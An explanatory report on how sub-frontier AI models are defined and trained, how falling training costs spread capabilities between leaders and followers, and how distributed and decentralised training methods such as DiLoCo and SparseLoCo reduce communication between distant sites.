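# Who can train sub-frontier AI models, and how their spread affects the frontier

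## What is a sub-frontier model?

A sub-frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that falls short of the best models of its day but can still do much of what they do. The frontier consists of the best models and the few companies that train them, which in December 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared public models on 3 December, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first.

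Many models are below the frontier. They include Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, both Chinese companies, and Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. They also include the smaller, cheaper models that frontier companies sell alongside their best ones. Rankings of this kind cover only public models. The leading companies have stronger models than they release, so the true frontier is some way ahead of the public one, and Raschka acknowledges that these companies may have reached the published scores earlier in private.

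### How developers train a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The function usually has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Text enters the model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words.

Training begins with pre-training, which starts from random parameters. A training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, which also uses most of the computing.

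*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six models and gives an unusually full account of the whole training process. The team pre-trained the largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, much of it synthetic. They then "mid-trained" it on 1.9 trillion tokens of longer, more carefully chosen documents. The next stage, post-training, teaches a model that predicts text to follow instructions and complete tasks. The team trained five specialist copies by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the outcome, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. They merged the copies by combining their weights, which took a few minutes, and finally trained the merged model on demonstrations. Post-training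 took 13.3 days in all.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 10 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The K2 Team's 7-billion-parameter model, pre-trained on 22 trillion tokens, needed about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, some fifteen times as much.

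Many recent models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token, so the rule should count only those active parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates 49 billion per token, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Total parameter count can therefore be a very poor guide to training compute. The K2 Team's 375-billion-parameter model activates about 23 billion parameters per token, and its pre-training took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The same team's 32-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token and was trained on more text, took about twice that.

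After training a model, a developer can keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude, or publish them. A model with published parameters is called open-weight, and others can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Few developers publish both. *The state of open source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires, though the K2 Team has since published its data, code and training logs. "Open-weight" and "sub-frontier" are different properties, though they often go together at present. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, is sub-frontier but closed.

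### Where to draw the line

There are three common ways to say that a model falls below the frontier:

1. By training compute: its developer used much less than the largest training runs of the day.
2. By score: it ranks well below the leader on an index of general capability.
3. By lag: frontier models reached the same score some months earlier.

Each leaves somebody to choose a cut-off, and no agreed cut-off exists.

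Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, and some laws use it to determine which models to regulate. But frontier companies seldom publish how much they use. The research organisation Epoch AI lists no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and marks its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 as speculative.

A capability index combines results from many tests, called benchmarks, into one number. For its Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its general ability, so success on a hard test counts for more than success on an easy one. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Developers can inflate a model's index score by tuning the model to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight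 models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

Lag measures in time how far a model trails closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), gives the usual formula. If a model released on date D scores S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more, the lag is D − T. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached that level, but Claude Fable 5 already stood at 60 on the same index. When the frontier has just jumped, a model can have a short lag and still be far behind in score.

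The disagreement between compute and score is far larger, as figures from Epoch AI show:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of GPT-4's compute and perhaps an eighty-sixth of Grok 4's. The model used less compute than the 2023 frontier but scores higher than every public model of 2024. This is partly because developers have learned to train more efficiently over time, but architecture also matters. The K2 Team trained two models on the same 22 trillion tokens, a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a model that activates under 5 billion. The latter needed about a seventh of the compute and matched the dense model or came within a few points of it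 on every benchmark in *K2-Horizon*.

Small models show this more clearly. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, activates only 3 billion parameters per token. Even if Alibaba had trained it on 45 trillion tokens, a very large corpus, the rule would give about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one six-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. Yet its score of 145 matches that of Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's flagship from August 2025. It scored 12 points below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released the same month, and was about ten months behind OpenAI's o3, which had passed 145 in April 2025. Score and lag roughly agree on how far the model is from the frontier, while compute gives a very different estimate.

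Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, makes compute even harder to interpret. The K2 Team's smallest model has 0.9 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP to train by the rule. The team finished it by distillation from several "teacher" models. The figure for the student excludes the compute used to train the teachers, so it understates the compute behind the student's ability. Anyone who already has a strong teacher can achieve a lot with little additional compute.

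A model's score also depends on which tests the benchmark includes. In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of its Intelligence Index with version 5, which includes harder and more private material. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and 46 on the new one, although the model itself had not changed. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi outscored every rival on one of the nine tests, which gives agents tasks in a computer terminal, but scored barely half as much as the leaders on two others.

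How close DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash appears to the frontier depends heavily on who tests it. DeepSeek trained the model on 45 trillion tokens with 8 to 16 billion active parameters, which works out to 2 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP under the rule. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that it matches closed frontier models on the vast majority of benchmarks but trails them in expert scientific work. Artificial Analysis gave an October version 32 points, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. The outside result deserves more weight because 60% of that index rests on questions or answers that developers cannot see. Amazon (2026) likewise calls Ergo a "frontier" open-weights model. In Amazon's own tests, on tasks it kept out of training, Ergo scored 65, ahead of the previous generation of closed models but 20 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

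The same model can count as frontier or sub-frontier depending on how long it reasons. Claude Opus 5.5, which led October's index, scores 58 when it reasons at full length. At its lowest reasoning setting, it costs a tenth as much per task but scores 35, which would count as sub-frontier.

### Falling behind without getting worse

"Sub-frontier" describes a model's rank, which can change even if the model doesn't. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after a closed model had first reached its score. By 3 December, Raschka put the lag at 93 days, though Kimi's score was still 337, on an index where Claude Fable 5.2 had 368. A fixed model's lag grows by a day every day, and the lag of a group of models can fall only when a new one is released.

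Sub-frontier models as a group can improve and still fall further behind the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since September 2024. If sub-frontier models improved by only 10 points a year, then after two years they would score 20 points higher but be 8 points further behind the frontier.

For many purposes, a model's absolute ability matters more than its distance from the frontier. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the published code for Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. The model produced working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports. GLM-5.3 was then more than half a year behind the frontier in cyber ability. That gap would protect Firefox users only if the browser's defenders were using the better models, and using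 them faster than attackers. Others can also remove the safeguards that a developer has trained into an open-weight model, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes.

The same holds for useful work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that helped push Anthropic's revenue past $65 billion a year. Mozilla goes further, saying that either an open or a closed model is good enough for tasks of under eight hours. That is generous, because the estimate is based on the length of task that a model completes about half the time. Still, a customer with ordinary work may never notice that the model is sub-frontier.

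A model's absolute ability can also rise after release. Whoever holds the weights can train them further, connect the model to better tools or let it work longer on each problem.

### Distributed and decentralised training

More organisations could reach this level if training no longer required one enormous data centre. Two developments could remove that requirement, and people often confuse them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes a distinction between them. In distributed training, a single organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers and connect them over the internet, as with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model organised by the startup Prime Intellect. Engineers used to call any run on more than one chip "distributed", but every large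 run now fits that description, so the narrower meaning is more useful.

INTELLECT-1 counts as decentralised training because many owners supplied its computers. Kryś and colleagues also require that no central entity coordinate the work, but by their own account no project had fully achieved this when they wrote. Under that test, decentralised training would have had no examples.

Distributed and decentralised training share much of their technology but favour different people. Distributed training helps companies that already lead, since it lets them draw on electricity from several places when no single site can supply enough. Decentralised training could let people with no large data centre pool the chips they have. In slides for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kryś and colleagues predict that "A broader group of actors will be able to produce (sub-frontier?) models".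 The question mark, which is in the original, leaves open whether those models would be behind the frontier. In their paper, they lean towards yes, because they expect the largest computing companies to stay ahead. Those companies can adopt any technique that works for volunteers and run it on far more chips.

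## Why does the same capability cost less to train each year, and who gains from it?

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper each year. The cost of training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match the model for a tenth of the price.

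*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses these examples to introduce a simple model of who benefits from falling training costs. In the model, the savings help developers of every size, and the biggest spenders stay ahead.

### From money to performance

The model has two steps. First, money buys compute:

b = f_h(i)

Here i is the investment in dollars, b is the compute budget in operations, and f_h is the price performance of the hardware. Then compute buys performance:

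p = f_a(b)

The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Performance, p, refers only to something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pilz and colleagues reserve "capability" for what a model can do in the real world, such as solving coding problems. Capabilities can appear abruptly while performance rises smoothly.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives performance as a function of money:

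p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

Better chips provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms achieve higher performance with the same computation. Any given investment in training therefore yields higher performance next year than this year.

This shift in the curve has two effects. The performance effect is that a developer with the same budget gets better performance. Because performance increases with spending, a developer can also match last year's performance on a smaller budget, which is the access effect. Researchers use both effects to measure progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, looks at the fall in compute for a fixed capability and the rise in capability for fixed compute.

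Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with three actors. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, such as a small AI company, has a moderate budget and doesn't try to lead. An individual or academic group has very little money. At first, none of them can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the secondary actor, and eventually the individual. Meanwhile, the large investor's models keep improving. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add that by the time the secondary actor reaches X, the large investor already has a further capability, Y.

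This example assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone has the same chips and methods, and that nobody uses a model somebody else trained. Open-weight models make the last assumption false. The other two matter even for developers who train everything themselves.

### A worked example

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, provide rates for a calculation. They assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, which amounts to a doubling every two years. They also assume that better algorithms make each operation go 2.8 times as far, a doubling about every eight months. Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) observed in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, so a dollar goes 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times as far after one year. If a capability costs $100 million to train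 today, its future cost is:

- after one year, $100 million ÷ 3.92 ≈ $26 million
- after two years, $100 million ÷ 3.92² ≈ $6.5 million
- after three years, $100 million ÷ 3.92³ ≈ $1.7 million

The same rates show how long a developer with less money has to wait:

years to wait = log(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly gain)

With the cost of a given capability falling 3.92-fold a year, a developer with $10 million waits log 10 ÷ log 3.92 ≈ 1.7 years to train what $100 million buys today, and one with $100,000 waits about five years. After 1.7 years, however, a leader still spending $100 million gets what $1 billion would buy today. The developer with $10 million therefore still has only a tenth of the leader's effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods), and that ratio stays the same as long as both budgets do.

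### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

The rate of 2.8 comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, and later estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews them and gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. That guess includes better training data and post-training as well as better algorithms.

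Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and concluded that training efficiency improves about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. But his main input is the falling cost of running models, not of training them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the cost of running models falls by a factor of about 3 a year, using the prices of open-weight models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes that fall mostly to distillation and argues that the similar training and running figures describe quite different things, so one may not confirm the other.

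Most estimates of how fast training efficiency improves rely on public models, and few of these have both known compute and known capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that month to a full year would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, annually. Epoch AI dismisses such cases as outliers, but its more sensible estimates also depend on small samples and questionable statistical assumptions.

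A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of the two. They compared how much compute each combination needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests. Efficiency improved by a factor of 1.57 a year. The experiment covers only pre-training, and only runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of what sub-frontier developers now use.

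### Did chips get cheaper in 2026?

The most widely quoted chip prices went up for developers who rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in April 2026 that one-year rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by 40%. It attributed the rise to demand, as Anthropic's sales had almost tripled in a quarter, use of open-weight models had soared, and newly funded AI companies also wanted chips.

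H100 rental prices kept rising in the autumn. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, Amazon's price for reserved H100s rose from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October, and Runpod's rose from $3.29 to $3.99. Lambda was charging $3.99, up from $2.99 in 2025. These are list prices, and large customers may negotiate lower ones.

Hardware may have kept improving, because the rate of 1.4 compares new chips with old ones, while these figures follow a single chip. A developer that buys newer chips may still get more operations per dollar. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, and Pilz and colleagues think the companies' internal teams probably pay less for them than outside customers do. But a small developer renting H100s got less compute for its money in 2026, contrary to the model's assumption.

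The table applies different rates of algorithmic progress to the $100 million example. The third column assumes that chips give 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, while the fourth assumes instead that rents rise by 40%. The last column uses the third column's assumption and shows how long a developer with $10 million would have to wait.

| Source of algorithmic rate | Gain per year | Cost after a year, better chips | Cost after a year, dearer rents | Wait with $10 million |
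|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | $45 million | $89 million | 35 months |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | $29 million | $56 million | 22 months |
| *Meek Models* | 2.8× | $26 million | $50 million | 20 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× | $7 million | $14 million | 10 months |

Algorithms have to improve by a factor of more than 1.4 a year to outweigh a 40% rise in the price of renting compute. All four rates are higher than that, so training to a fixed level of capability probably still got cheaper in 2026, even for developers who rent. At the lowest rate, though, their saving would have been very small.

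### Do small developers gain as much from better algorithms?

Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines the sources of that gain. Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a small modern language model one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from an older network design, gave a gain of 7.9 times at small scale. Adding published estimates for better data, mixture-of-experts designs and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76 times, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

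They found a likely explanation in how gains change with scale. Some improvements save the same proportion of compute in every run, while others save a larger proportion in larger runs. Suppose a model's avoidable prediction error falls with compute C in proportion to C^(−α) under an old method and C^(−β) under a new one. To match the old method's result at compute C, the new method needs compute proportional to C^(α/β), so it reduces the compute needed by a factor proportional to C^(1 − α/β). This factor is the same at every scale if α and β are equal, and grows with the size of the run if β is larger.

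The Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, seems to be an improvement of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. Based on Epoch AI's reading of the results, the Transformer was about 6 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text multiplies that by 3.7, and smaller changes bring the total gain to about 3,360-fold.

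A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years averages 2.1-fold a year. The 76-fold gain at small scale averages about 1.5-fold, close to what Patel and Han measured with a different method and over different years. Combined with hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year, the small-scale gain would cut a hobbyist's costs by about half each year, compared with three-quarters in the *Meek Models* calculation.

The large-scale figure is much less certain than the small-scale one. The biggest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extended the LSTM trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also tuned Transformers far more than large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data and covered methods only up to 2023.

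Even if the trend holds, most sub-frontier developers train at a large enough scale to benefit. The K2 Team's largest model took roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, over a hundred times the budget at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate the 3,360-fold gain. An organisation such as Moonshot would therefore benefit, while individuals and many academic groups would miss out.

Newer methods could still favour companies with the largest runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. The K2 Team's roughly sevenfold saving suggests that sub-frontier runs are large enough to benefit a great deal from mixture-of-experts designs.

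Better data, by contrast, may favor small developers. In Patel and Han's experiment, improvements in data from 2019 to 2025 cut the compute needed for the same capability by a factor of 12, while improvements in the training recipe cut it by a factor of only 3.7. They suspect that careful selection of text matters more for small models than for large ones, because small models have little room for anything useless. The text collections they tested were public, so a small developer could have had this gain by downloading them.

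Small developers are at more of a disadvantage in finding new methods. An idea that works only in large runs shows little benefit in a small one, so a small developer may reasonably discard it. They can adopt it later only if whoever discovered it makes it public.

### How much do secret methods matter?

The largest developers publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but gave almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect unpublished methods to spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change companies. Until they do, two developers with equal budgets can get very different results.

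In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure this advantage. They collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, release period and developer. If a company's models consistently scored higher than their compute and release period would predict, the researchers attributed the difference to better methods.

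At the frontier, compute accounted for roughly 80 to 90% of performance. The compute used to train the best model in the dataset grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency by only 7.5 times. The 5,000-fold estimate is probably too high, because the dataset's leading model for the first period, which runs to September 2023, is Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had released the stronger GPT-4 that March. Starting from GPT-4 would show slower growth in compute, and better methods would account for more of the performance.

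Methods mattered much more below the frontier. The least compute a major developer needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, with secret and shared methods contributing about equally. Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. A newcomer that can afford the chips may therefore still need several times the budget of an experienced rival to train an equally good small model.

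Some of this "secret sauce" comes from other developers' compute. Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of it, and Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic text. The compute totals for such models leave out their teachers' compute. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute.

Distillation also produces one of the two effects that Pilz and colleagues derive together, largely without the other. Epoch AI points out that it makes existing capabilities cheaper to reproduce but doesn't let a developer go beyond them on the same compute. Followers therefore gain access, while the leader gains little because it has no stronger model to learn from. To the extent that recent progress comes from distillation, it helps those behind more than Pilz and colleagues' original model implies.

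The best evidence on the leaders' methods comes from data they usually keep private. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, while noting that this would show competitors where the company stood. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

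If new methods caused this and OpenAI alone has them, the assumption of equal access has become much less realistic. But the loss record doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had trouble scaling up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, much of the acceleration is catching up, and it is weak evidence of how fast efficiency will improve from now on.

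### Rising budgets, ceilings and lock-in

The leaders' spending has also grown. The compute used in the largest training runs has increased about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Meek Models* uses the same rate and divides it by the 1.4-fold annual improvement in hardware to estimate that investment grows about 3.57-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4). At that rate, a leader that spends $100 million today would spend about $1.3 billion two years from now. Because chips and algorithms would also have improved, that $1.3 billion would buy what almost $20 billion buys today.

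A follower on a fixed budget then falls further behind each year. Its effective compute grows by a factor of 3.92 a year, while the leader's grows by a factor of 14. The leader achieved the follower's yearly growth in log 3.92 ÷ log 14 ≈ 0.52 years, so the follower's lag grows by almost six months each year. If the follower raised its spending as fast as the leader, the lag would stay the same. Diminishing returns to compute could still narrow the difference in performance, which is the main argument of *Meek Models*.

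Leading developers have put much of the saving into better models instead of cheaper ones. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, while the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10. The falling price benefits users who need only last year's capability.

Followers benefit when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved them little since. A voice assistant that understands a fixed list of commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words. Once a leader reaches the ceiling, the performance effect stops helping it, while the access effect continues to lower costs for everyone else. General-purpose models are still improving quickly, but many of the jobs people give them have a ceiling.

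In some markets even a tiny lead is valuable, and a follower that is nearly as good may earn almost nothing. A trading firm whose model is slightly faster or more accurate than its rivals' can take most of the profit. Pilz and colleagues expect something similar in law, where one side's argument has to beat the other's.

A leader can also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage. Google built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which makes it inconvenient for people to switch to an equally good rival. A leader can use its early profits to expand and lower its unit costs, so a newcomer would have to compete with those lower costs even after training an equally good model.

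## How can one model be trained on computers that are far apart?

Most large training runs use data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the text in each training step. It then calculates a gradient, which has one number for each parameter, showing how to adjust it to improve the model's predictions. The groups exchange and average their gradients, then all make the same adjustment, so their copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until this exchange has finished.

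This works in a data centre because the connections are extremely fast. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and separate servers exchange tens, according to *Agora* (2026), by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, or 0.0075 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over such connections. At each step, a participant sends a gradient and receives the average, at 32 bits per number:

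2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 steps to train, so communication alone would take about 5,000 years.

### DiLoCo: exchanging updates every few hundred steps

Copies of a model don't have to stay identical throughout training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let distant sites train separately for hundreds of steps before reconciling their copies. The method repeats a cycle:

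1. Every site starts with a copy of the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for H "inner" steps, without contacting the others. Site i ends up with parameters θ_i.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved: Δ_i = θ − θ_i. This is its pseudo-gradient.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients to get Δ.
5. An "outer" step uses Δ to update θ, and every site copies the result.

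An ordinary training step subtracts a gradient from the parameters, which is why the pseudo-gradient is the start minus the end and not the reverse. If the outer step simply subtracted Δ, the new model would be the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of past movement:

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here μ sets how much past movement counts, and η is the size of the outer step. Momentum worked better than plain averaging in Douillard and colleagues' tests. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) points out that Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so the justification is mostly experimental.

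In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower means better predictions. Ordinary data parallelism with the same compute and text reached 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication. Training a single copy for eight times as many steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

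Douillard and colleagues also gave each worker text on different subjects, which might have made the copies of the model diverge, but the final model was about as good as with a random split. However, their largest model had only 400 million parameters, and a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would still need about ten years of communication even with only one exchange every 500 steps.

### Sending the update in pieces

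DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent but not smaller. Every few hundred steps, each site has to send a full set of numbers all at once, and training stops until the average comes back. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) changed this in three ways.

Each site divides its copy of the model into fragments, each a few layers deep, and the sites synchronise the fragments at different times. With two fragments, each synchronised every 100 steps (H = 100), the sites exchange one at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Staggering the exchanges leaves the total amount of data unchanged, but the connection doesn't have to carry it all at once. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit, then blend the averaged version into their own when it arrives. They send each number in 4 bits, one for its sign and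 three for its rough size.

On a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens of text, the combination reached the same loss as ordinary data parallelism while exchanging 11 terabytes of data instead of 4,418, a 400-fold reduction. Over a connection of 1 gigabit a second, training would take an estimated 8.75 hours, compared with 1,097 hours for data parallelism.

Because training continues during the exchange, each averaged fragment is slightly out of date when it arrives. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, though they recommend no more than five. Dividing the model into fragments seems to be important for tolerating the delay. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model used a five-step delay but synchronised the whole model at once, and training broke down after about 900 steps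 with one group of settings and about 500 with another.

### Letting sites run at their own speed

Streaming DiLoCo still requires every site to take part in each exchange, so a single failure can halt the run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) removed this requirement. Each site trains continuously and reports its progress to a central synchroniser. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits for a minimum number of sites to report, which can be one. It then allows a short grace period for others to join and averages the versions it has, giving failed sites no weight in that round. Finally, it takes the outer step and sends back the result.

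The average gives more weight to sites that have processed more text since their last update:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

The second factor favours sites that processed more text in each step, because their updates are less noisy.

The team trained a model with 5 billion parameters while simulating the failures that 1.2 million chips would suffer if each failed once a year. At that rate, a chip fails every 26 seconds. With eight independent sites, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for an ordinary run that could reconfigure itself around failed chips. The two runs produced models that averaged 69.8 and 69.7 on text benchmarks.

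The grace period made a large difference in a smaller test with two generations of Google's chips. The model scored 54.4 on text when the synchroniser waited for all eight sites. When the synchroniser accepted the first site to report, no site sat idle, but the score fell to 51.4. Adding the grace period raised the score to 55.3, still with no idle time.

Decoupled DiLoCo, a distributed training method, may help the largest developers most, because runs with more chips have more failures. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team also found that the method did better relative to ordinary training at larger scales.

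### SparseLoCo: sending only the biggest changes

For training over the internet, even a 4-bit number for every parameter is a lot of data. SparseLoCo sends only the largest changes and saves the rest for later. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used it to train a model with 72 billion parameters on computers belonging to many different people. In each round, participant r calculates:

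Δ_r = θ − θ_r

S_r = Q(Top-k(βe_r + Δ_r))

new e_r = βe_r + Δ_r − S_r

The first line is DiLoCo's pseudo-gradient. In the second, e_r is a store of changes left over from earlier rounds. The participant adds these to the new changes, picks the largest (Top-k), compresses them (Q) and sends the result, S_r. The third line puts whatever it didn't send back into the store. Everyone then makes the same update, with a step size of α:

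θ ← θ − α × (average of all S_r)

The store is a form of error feedback, and it keeps small but consistent changes from being lost. Suppose a parameter needs to move by an amount d in every round, but d is too small to be sent. With β = 0.95, the amount waiting to be sent is d in the first round, 1.95d in the second and 2.85d in the third. It can build up to 20d, so it will probably become large enough to send eventually. Changes that go up in one round and down in the next mostly cancel out.

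Douillard and colleagues found that setting some values to zero damaged training much more than using fewer bits for all of them. SparseLoCo uses error feedback to address this problem, although the store of omitted values loses 5% of its old contents each round.

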